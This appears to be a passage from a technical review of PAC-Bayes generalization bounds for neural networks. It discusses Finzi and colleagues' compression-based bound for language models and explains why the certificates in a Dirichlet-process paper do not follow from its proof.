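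$$R + C\log V + \Sigma\sqrt C + \sqrt{2C} + \text{(loss from rounding)}, \qquad C \approx \frac{\text{weights}}{\text{tokens}}\; b\log 2.$$

The factor $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. $C$ does not grow with the model if the ratio of weights to tokens stays the same. Finzi and colleagues found that both $\Sigma$ and the loss from rounding fall as models grow, so the certified gap should fall too.

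For typical values, Finzi and colleagues estimated a gap of about 1.8 nats, which, added to a training loss of about 2, gives a bound of 3.8 nats. This is far below the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing, but it corresponds to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss. More than 80% of the gap comes from $C\log V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$, which depend only on $C$ and the vocabulary. The gap can therefore shrink a lot only if larger models need fewer bits per weight or if developers train on more tokens. With 200 tokens per weight and the other values unchanged, it would be about 0.4 nats. Finzi and colleagues also gave evidence for the first possibility, since the information a model stores grows more slowly than its number of weights.

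### A prior over data distributions

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, claimed to remove the number of weights from the bound without splitting the data. The method starts with a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over data distributions. Training a network on a data distribution drawn from this process gives random weights, and the distribution of those weights is the prior. The posterior comes from the same procedure after updating the Dirichlet process with the training examples. The user must choose a base distribution and a number expressing confidence in it, and divide the data space into cells without using the labels.

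Vashishtha reported MNIST certificates for six networks with 7,850 to 4.2 million weights, trained on all 60,000 images. The certificates ranged from 0.161 for the smallest network, which had a test error of 0.077, to 0.088 for the largest, which had a test error of 0.008. Each certificate is the network's training error plus 0.087.

These certificates do not follow from the proof. The proof correctly shows that the KL divergence between the two distributions over weights is at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. The theorem then replaces this upper bound with a divergence computed from the cell counts. Merging data into cells can only lower a divergence, so the replacement is too small. The theorem allows any division into cells, including a single cell containing all the data, for which the computed divergence is zero. A network that memorised coin-toss labels would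 then get a certificate close to zero even though its true error is 0.5.

Using the full divergence cannot fix the bound, because it is infinite for the uniform base distribution in the experiments. This is because a distribution drawn from the updated process gives positive probability to each training example, while one drawn from the original process almost surely gives them none. In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 certificate of 0.1667 for a network with about 13 million weights, which contradicts Vashishtha's further claim that bounds with split data are vacuous for networks with more than a million.
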